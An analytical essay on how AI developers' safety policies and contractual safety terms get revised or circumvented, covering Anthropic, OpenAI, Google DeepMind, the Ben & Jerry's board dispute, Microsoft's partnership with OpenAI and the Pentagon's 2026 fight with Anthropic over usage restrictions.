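On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, recruited by a state or not. Anthropic argued that the main danger was many people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. That argument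 is reasonable for biological weapons, but Anthropic made it just before it would have had to meet the stricter standard.

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its safety policy four times in under five months. The April 2 revision mostly clarified the policy, including by stating that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. On April 29 it strengthened the policy by letting the trust demand an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

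Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the definition of a highly capable model, which determines when the pause conditions and the compulsory outside review apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the overall pace of AI progress. The second condition would not be met if AI tools made research two and a half times as productive but progress from other sources slowed so much that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic reasons that the existing trend may continue in that case, and it wants to detect runaway self-improvement. However, the company would then depend heavily on AI for its research without yet being required to get an outside review.

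Version 3.4 also narrowed who must receive the complete Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The others get a version with minimal cuts. The change protects secrets as the company grows, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, with two capability thresholds for each. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards.

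When OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. This is stricter than Anthropic's 2026 policy because it requires a rival to have acted first. But staying more protective is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI decides for itself whether the overall risk has risen.

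A critical review of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that it is very unclear how much assurance the safeguards must provide. The central requirement is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's executives decide what is sufficient. The Decoder noted that the rewrite followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had allowed a good balance.

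OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and update it if necessary. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months, and that it still described the company's structure from before the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI may have reviewed it privately and left it unchanged, which would technically keep the promise, but a careful review would probably have caught the outdated description. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal compliance that May, but it did not replace the old one.

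OpenAI more clearly failed to follow its plan to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level for hacking. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had. It had still not updated the framework, so there was no prior standard for the safeguards such a model needed. OpenAI designed the safeguards over the summer and then judged them good enough.

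Even so, the framework seems to have affected OpenAI's decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on August 28. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. When Astra came out, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, even though Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

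This is better evidence of a policy working under commercial pressure than anything in Anthropic's record on pausing, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, so it slowed down rather than halted, and the delay lasted weeks. The Hugging Face attack had also just embarrassed the company and attracted officials' attention, so it might have paused without any framework. The two-week pause in particular was a response to the attack. The restrictions on Astra's hacking abilities are easier to attribute to the framework, because Astra had no part in the attack and OpenAI's tests had put it above a threshold written in 2025.

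The threshold mattered because hacking was on OpenAI's list. Anthropic had never made hacking a formal category, and it removed the remaining references to hacking in version 3.0 of its policy. So when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos that spring, no hacking threshold required it to.

OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any major training run before continuing it, and said OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced such documents, as well as reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. It also let four outside organisations begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company,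 according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These changes are stricter than the 2025 framework and probably expensive, but OpenAI can still reverse them.

### Google DeepMind and the late model card

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework also sets capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, and matches them with safeguards. The best-known dispute over the company's safety practices was about the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the card until about three weeks later. Google said this was because the first release was experimental.

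The delay was short, and there is no sign that it hurt anyone. But people outside Google were already using the model and couldn't check its safety test results. Google got this extra time without rewriting a policy, by deciding that an experimental release didn't count as a full one.

### Telling learning from cost-cutting

Companies have good reasons to revise these policies, because nobody in 2023 knew how to test models well or which safeguards would work. But a company may also revise a policy to save itself trouble. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the company would still have wanted the change if the old requirement had taken no money or effort to meet. If so, the revision probably reflects learning. Otherwise, it removes a burden.

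| Revision | Company's reason | Still wanted if the old rule were free? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: test every six months, not three | Rushed tests were worse | Partly |
| OpenAI, April 2025: test safeguards directly, not by repeating capability tests | The old method was flawed | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025: allow weaker safeguards if a rival has released a risky model | Its own safeguards would then prevent less harm | No |
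| Anthropic, May 2025: exclude sophisticated insiders | They add little to the risk | Probably not |
| Anthropic, February 2026: drop the general promise to pause | A lone pause may not help | No |
| Anthropic, April 2026: let the trust demand outside reviews | More outside scrutiny | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026: redefine "highly capable" | Better detection of runaway progress | Unclear |

The February 2026 change fails the test because Anthropic's argument for it depends on the risk of falling behind rivals. If Anthropic could pause without losing ground, it would have no reason to give up the promise.

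A revision that removes a burden on the company can still be right, since some burdensome precautions achieve nothing, but it should have to meet a higher standard of proof. The company should give evidence that outsiders can check, make the change well before the old rule would apply to a particular model, and replace the lost protection with something that can also stop a release. The 2025 change to the insider rule came eight days before the rule would have applied. The 2026 change was made further in advance, but it replaced the pause with Risk Reports, which can inform people about a danger but cannot stop a release.

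### Who can hold a company to its own policy?

At OpenAI, the chief executive can change the framework that governs his own decisions, unless the board intervenes. Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy, which is a stronger check but did not stop the company from dropping its promise to pause. Neither company needs anyone else's permission. The people who apply the rules day to day are also insiders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee, and OpenAI's executives can replace the members of the Safety Advisory Group when their one-year terms end.

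A breach of Anthropic's safety policy is easier to notice than a breach at many companies. Staff can report one anonymously, at least 200 of them see the full Risk Report, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures. Anthropic itself disclosed the late tests in 2024. But these checks can't detect a breach if a company first rewrites its policy to allow what it plans to do.

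No outsider can compel a remedy under the policies themselves, although several laws now require companies to publish such policies and some penalise breaking them. Where no such penalty applies, a company mainly risks its reputation. Anthropic's change drew critical headlines, and the company lost the trust of some of the people who had followed its promises most closely. Nine months later, investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

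## Safety terms in private contracts: DeepMind, Ben and Jerry's, and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI

A company can change its own safety policy at any time, but it needs the other party's consent to change a contract, so a safety term should last longer in a contract. DeepMind's founders got such terms when they sold their company to Google, Ben & Jerry's got similar protection for its social mission from Unilever, and OpenAI agreed to safety-related terms with Microsoft.

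### DeepMind's conditions for joining Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. It paid $600 million according to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article about the two companies' struggle for control, though other reports range from $400 million to $650 million. DeepMind's founders reportedly made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on military use. The article also described a signed Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under the ethics board's control.

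Google and DeepMind have never published that agreement or said who sat on the board. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) describes a 2015 board meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Later that year Musk, who was at the meeting, helped found OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind. There is no public sign that the board met again.

DeepMind's managers then spent years asking Google for more independence. They thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists two of their proposals: a partial spin-off and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. A review board of mostly Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead.

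The founders had much less bargaining power in 2021 than in 2014, when they could refuse to sell. Google now owned the company and paid for its research, and Alphabet had recently written off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could still threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave the technology behind.

It is less clear what happened to the ban on military use. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes an interview with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive. The interviewer reminded Hassabis that he had signed a contract in 2014 to keep the technology out of military hands, and that Google now sold it to several armed forces. Hassabis denied having compromised. He said that the world had become more dangerous and companies needed to work with governments. In the quoted answer, he neither disputed that the contract existed nor explained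 how it ended.

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google made a separate, public pledge on weapons in a set of AI principles. The principles ruled out weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", as well as surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge affected at least one large decision. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract that year, citing the principles, though it also said it lacked government certification for some of the work.

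On February 4, 2025, Google removed both prohibitions and announced the change in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. It needed nobody's permission to do so. This left a general commitment to proceed only where the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. By April 2026, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. Turner, a research scientist who resigned over that agreement, argues that a principle has to rule something out in advance, because otherwise a company can always persuade itself to make an exception.

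Google's internal reviewers can still stop a project. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone contest in February 2026 after an ethics review, although the company officially blamed a lack of resources. But the reviewers work in private, and without the prohibitions they have no fixed rule to cite when an executive disagrees.

The weapons pledge was public, but no outsider had a contractual right to enforce it. The 2014 terms may have been enforceable, but probably only by the founders, who had become senior Google employees and would have had to sue their own employer over a document the public had never seen.

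### The independent board at Ben & Jerry's

The contract that protected Ben & Jerry's is much better documented, because the parties have argued about it in court since 2022. It concerns ice cream and political activism rather than dangerous technology, but it created a board with a job like that of an AI company's safety body. The board was supposed to protect a mission from owners who had bought the company to make money.

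Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. The governing documents set up a board of eleven. Unilever appointed two directors, and the other nine, known as Class I or independent directors, chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission. It could also stop the chief executive from introducing a product, changing product standards or licensing the brand in a way that damaged the brand's integrity. Unilever kept all other powers, including the choice of chief executive, through whom it controlled the company's money and staff.

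Unilever also promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which Ben & Jerry's Foundation filed jointly with the former directors, quotes Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, on how long the arrangement would last: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

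For about twenty years the board seems to have had some influence over costly decisions. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By the board's account, it objected that the closure would conflict with the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open. The directors also say they resisted cheaper ingredients. These claims come from one side of a lawsuit, but keeping a factory open is the kind of decision that shows a safeguard still works in practice.

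### How Unilever got around the board

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory and would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its products in Israel. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

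The board sued Unilever on July 5, 2022, after Unilever completed the transfer. The merger agreement specified that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's could get a court order to prevent one. A judge nevertheless refused to block the transfer that August because the board had not shown that the transfer would cause such damage. The two sides settled in December, and Zinger kept his rights. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and, under a later amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to a Palestinian almond business.

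Unilever's settlement was worth about $25 million, spread over a decade, when its shares were worth well over $100 billion. Honouring the decision of Ben and Jerry's board could have meant more divestment, lawsuits and trouble with investors. The penalty was far smaller than the cost of compliance, so it gave Unilever little financial reason to keep its promise.

The settlement soon led to new disputes. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, chose recipients for the donations, and Unilever refused to approve them. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that the refusal was reasonable. The directors sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They later added an allegation that it had blocked a post criticising Donald Trump. They also alleged that a Unilever executive, Peter ter Kulve, had told Ben & Jerry's chief executive to fix the board: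 "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says the chief executive resigned voluntarily.

### The board under Magnum

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Within days Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The new bylaws also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone and the other two had links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

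The merger agreement barred the owner from removing independent directors without a request from their colleagues, but it also allowed for directors to be ineligible. Magnum says that the directors became ineligible and that it removed nobody. The former directors reply that the agreement does not limit their years of service, and that an owner who can invent new grounds for disqualification can remove anyone. Their reading fits the purpose of the promise better, because under Magnum's reading the owner could avoid the ban on removals by adding an eligibility rule.

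Magnum also accused Mittal, the former chair, of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation. Misconduct could justify removing a chair, but it would not explain rules that emptied every independent seat.

Most of the independent directors' case against Unilever failed because they were not entitled to bring it. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. But on August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers "do not include the right to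 sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". He acknowledged that this was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board.

Ben and Jerry's management could presumably still sue on the company's behalf, but Magnum appoints the chief executive, so Magnum would in effect have to approve a lawsuit against itself.

*Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel) reports that Castel still let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments that Unilever had allegedly missed. They may yet win a ruling that Magnum disqualified them unlawfully, but Magnum did not wait for one. On August 26, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reports that the new directors have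 worked on civil rights, free speech, and environmental and social justice. A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly.

The board therefore still formally exists, and its members may care about the same causes. But they owe their seats to a process the owner started, and they know what happened to their predecessors.

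### Did the board have too much power or too little?

Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as a warning to investors in AI companies. They worry that mission guardians may do too much, because investors cannot replace them and no pay scheme can reward them for serving something as vague as the public good. They define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the risk that guardians both harm investors and defeat their own mission. They argue that Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value and ultimately made sales in Israel permanent. They put OpenAI's board in the same category because its dismissal of Sam Altman endangered investors and ended with Altman back in charge.

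Their solution is a "kill switch" like Anthropic's. They accept that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they doubt that many companies will ever choose guardians that investors cannot dismiss.

Their evidence that the board harmed investors is mixed. They report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, and Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever had just published disappointing results, and rising commodity prices were cutting into its expected profits, so although the boycott clearly cost Unilever something, the fall in its share price does not show how much. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute that the paper covers.

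The other half of their argument equally supports a different conclusion. Ben and Jerry's board got the opposite of what it wanted because Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights without the board's consent and no court stopped it in time. A board that could have enforced its veto quickly might have hurt investors more, but it would not have defeated its own mission. OpenAI's board similarly had the power to make a valid decision but not to sustain it.

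Fried and Reiter's argument about judgement is stronger. They argue that the boycott had little to do with the company's historical mission, which included sustainable farming and support for nonprofits. An AI safety body could similarly stretch its mandate, or block a harmless product out of misplaced caution. This risk is a good reason to define the body's powers precisely and let a neutral party review its decisions. It is a weaker reason to let investors dismiss the body, because its caution would cost them money whether or not it was justified.

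### The joint safety board at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before either company released them. Both companies could be liable for a bad release, so each had some reason to check the other. They have not published the agreement behind the board or a record of its decisions.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, on users in India without getting the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but said approval came afterwards.

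Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that OpenAI's directors learned of the missed review by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, which showed approval for only one.

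Hagey describes a similar incident involving GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said the model did not need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the top lawyer, who denied having said so.

OpenAI had good reason to object to the test in India, because Microsoft had released OpenAI's unfinished model without a safety check the two companies had agreed on. But there is no public sign that OpenAI sought a penalty or threatened to sue. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied nearly all its computing power. It also planned to build GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, which would help both companies. A lawsuit would have put all this at risk, and a win would only have delayed a product that OpenAI wanted to succeed.

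The joint board presumably reviewed other models and may have improved some of them. But Microsoft skipped a review of the most important model of that period and lost little by doing so.

### The clause about artificial general intelligence

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also contained a term meant to keep the most powerful technology out of commercial hands. Microsoft's licence excluded artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built such a system.

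This gave the board unusual power over OpenAI's largest investor. It also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to use that power, because a declaration would free the company from sharing its best technology and, eventually, its revenue. Microsoft had an equally strong reason to resist a declaration, so a clause written to serve humanity could easily become a dispute about money between the two companies.

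The two companies changed the clause in stages.

| Date | What the companies agreed | Effect on the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board decides when it has reached artificial general intelligence, and Microsoft has no rights to it | The board can cut Microsoft off |
| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | A financial test: systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | It takes effect only once investors can expect their money |
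| October 2025 | An independent expert panel must verify any declaration, and Microsoft keeps rights to models and products until 2032 regardless | A declaration costs Microsoft much less |
| April 2026 | OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, whatever its technology can do | A declaration no longer affects those payments |

Under the 2023 test, which The Information reported, an extremely dangerous system could fail to count as AGI because it was not profitable enough. The clause was supposed to apply when the technology became too important to leave to investors, but the test delayed this until the technology was valuable enough to pay them.

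The expert panel was an improvement in one way, because a neutral group is less likely than either company to base its decision on who gains. But by the time independent experts had a say, much less depended on their verdict, because Microsoft's rights had been extended to models and products built after artificial general intelligence. Microsoft agreed to "appropriate safety guardrails" for these, a phrase the companies' announcement did not define.

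OpenAI gave up the clause largely because it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. In the same deal, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Both companies agreed to every change, so neither broke a promise. Members of the public had no right to object, although the clause had supposedly protected them.

### Why the contracts gave way

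The five questions have different answers in each case.

| | DeepMind's 2014 conditions | Ben & Jerry's independent board | OpenAI's terms with Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule? | Google and the founders, in private | Both sides by agreement, though Magnum changed the bylaws alone | The two companies |
| Who can remove the overseers? | Unknown on paper, Google in practice | A majority of the independent directors, until Magnum's new rules | Presumably the two companies |
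| Who can see a breach? | Insiders | The directors, and often the public | Insiders |
| Who can compel a remedy? | The founders, if anyone | The directors on a few claims, management on the rest | Either company |
| What does defiance cost? | Staff and reputation | About $25 million and years of litigation | Friction with a partner |

A promise made in a sale is hard to enforce because the buyer soon owns the business to which it made the promise. DeepMind became part of Google, and at Ben & Jerry's, the company with the right to sue belonged to the company it would have had to sue. Founders who want a promise to survive a sale should therefore give someone the buyer will not own an explicit right to enforce it. Castel did not find a general right to sue among the many powers given to Ben & Jerry's directors.

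Contract law is also poorly suited to protecting the public. Courts normally compensate the injured party for the money it lost, but a board that defends a social mission may have lost none. A judge can instead order the company to keep its promise, but may refuse, as one did in 2022, or rule too late to matter.

Microsoft and OpenAI remained separate companies, so either could have enforced the safety terms against the other, but they had little reason to because both gained from early releases. Ben & Jerry's independent directors gained nothing from sales in Israel, and they were the only guardians in the three cases who went to court.

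Ben and Jerry's contractual protections also lasted the longest. Google dropped its weapons pledge in a blog post, and Anthropic, with its board's approval, dropped its promise to pause. Unilever and Magnum needed more than four years after the boycott announcement to remove the independent directors, and they faced two lawsuits during that time. Magnum still has to defend its new eligibility rules in court. A contract can therefore protect a mission better than a company's own policy does if the person who can enforce it is independent and willing to sue, but even then it mainly delays changes.

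OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California avoids some of these weaknesses. Its terms are public, OpenAI cannot end it alone, and the attorney general who can enforce it does not share in OpenAI's profits. In a 2025 law article, Fan and Nguyen go further and propose changing corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up, so that investors and founders could not bargain it away.

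### Customers and insurers

Business customers and insurers could also refuse to deal with a developer that takes too many risks, but there is little public evidence that they do. Safety terms in ordinary AI contracts mostly bind the customer, through developers' usage policies, which forbid certain uses of their models. Large customers often ask about privacy, data security and reliability, but no major private customer appears to have announced that it would buy a model only if outsiders had tested it for dangerous capabilities, or only if the developer kept to its safety framework.

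Insurers are better placed to enforce safety than most business partners because they lose money when something goes wrong. An insurer can demand an inspection, raise its price or refuse cover without going to court. So far, though, some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

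A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance to safety by offering cover for AI agents that meet its own standard, which includes outside testing. This is useful for a business whose customer-service agent might give a client false information, but it does not govern how a developer trains its most powerful models. Insurers also limit how much they will pay, so they would bear only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe. And a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can go without insurance unless a law or a large customer requires it.

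## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms

Few private customers seem to ask AI developers for stricter safety practices, and the Pentagon, a very large public customer, has demanded looser ones. In February 2026 it told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on the military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

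### How a usage policy enters a government contract

When an agency buys software, it adds its own clauses to the contract, and the supplier can accept them or lose the sale. The supplier also has its own terms, which for an AI developer include its usage policy. American agencies generally buy commercial software under the supplier's standard licence unless it conflicts with federal law or the agency's needs.

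The Pentagon got Claude largely through other companies, such as the software firm Palantir, and these companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the policy let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The latter roughly means letting AI attack people without a human decision.

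Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. The government version only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also cannot read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic might have learned of it from press reports. The Pentagon still tried hard to remove clauses it could have quietly ignored, which suggests that its lawyers and contractors expected to follow them.

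### From the demand to the ban

Relations had been good before the dispute. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

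On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened otherwise to either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was therefore treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

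Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Trump announced the government-wide ban the next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began cutting off access within days.

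Hegseth signed the formal designation later, on March 3, relying on a four-page memo that Under Secretary Emil Michael had written the day before. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The money at stake

The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic had announced that February that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so giving up the contract would have cost it fairly little, less than 1% of its revenue.

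Anthropic told the court that the full set of threatened measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

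This kind of threat raises *C*, the cost term in the condition for keeping a costly promise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would lose a $200 million contract by refusing to drop a safeguard, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the government will also impose a ban costing it $4 billion. The threat of a ban raises the expected cost of refusing from $200 million to $1.2 billion. On the other side of the condition, *p* was zero because nobody could have penalised Anthropic for agreeing to new terms. Its only reasons to refuse were its reputation, its staff and its executives' own convictions.

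The refusal helped Anthropic's reputation with some people, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend. Anthropic's estimate of its losses was a forecast it made to win a lawsuit, and a judge blocked the measures within a month, so nobody knows how much the full ban would have cost.

### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had issued designations under two laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes the designation under an older defence procurement law from the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

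| | Older procurement law | 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Before the ruling | Judge blocked the designation on March 26 | Court refused to suspend it on April 8 |
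| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2–1 |
| Effect | Designation set aside | Designation stays in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. Lin also found that the law did not let Hegseth bar defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

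The judges in Washington were more deferential. They refused to suspend the designation, contrasting the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of a court managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

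Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao in the September ruling, held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and might have no kill switch, but reasoned that Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves and that the Pentagon would need new versions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms.

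The two courts disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas thought he acted because the company had refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. Katsas's explanation leaves safety restrictions less protected, because a supplier that refused the same term politely and in private would be just as exposed to designation. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. If so, the public would hear less about which safeguards suppliers had given up.

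On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

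Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but did not let it punish the one it rejected. The legal blog Notice & Comment contrasts the rarely used 2018 law with the ordinary procurement channels through which the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI?

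The government's main argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress decides what is lawful, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. If that is accurate, an officer facing an attack might have had to wait for Anthropic to answer a call.

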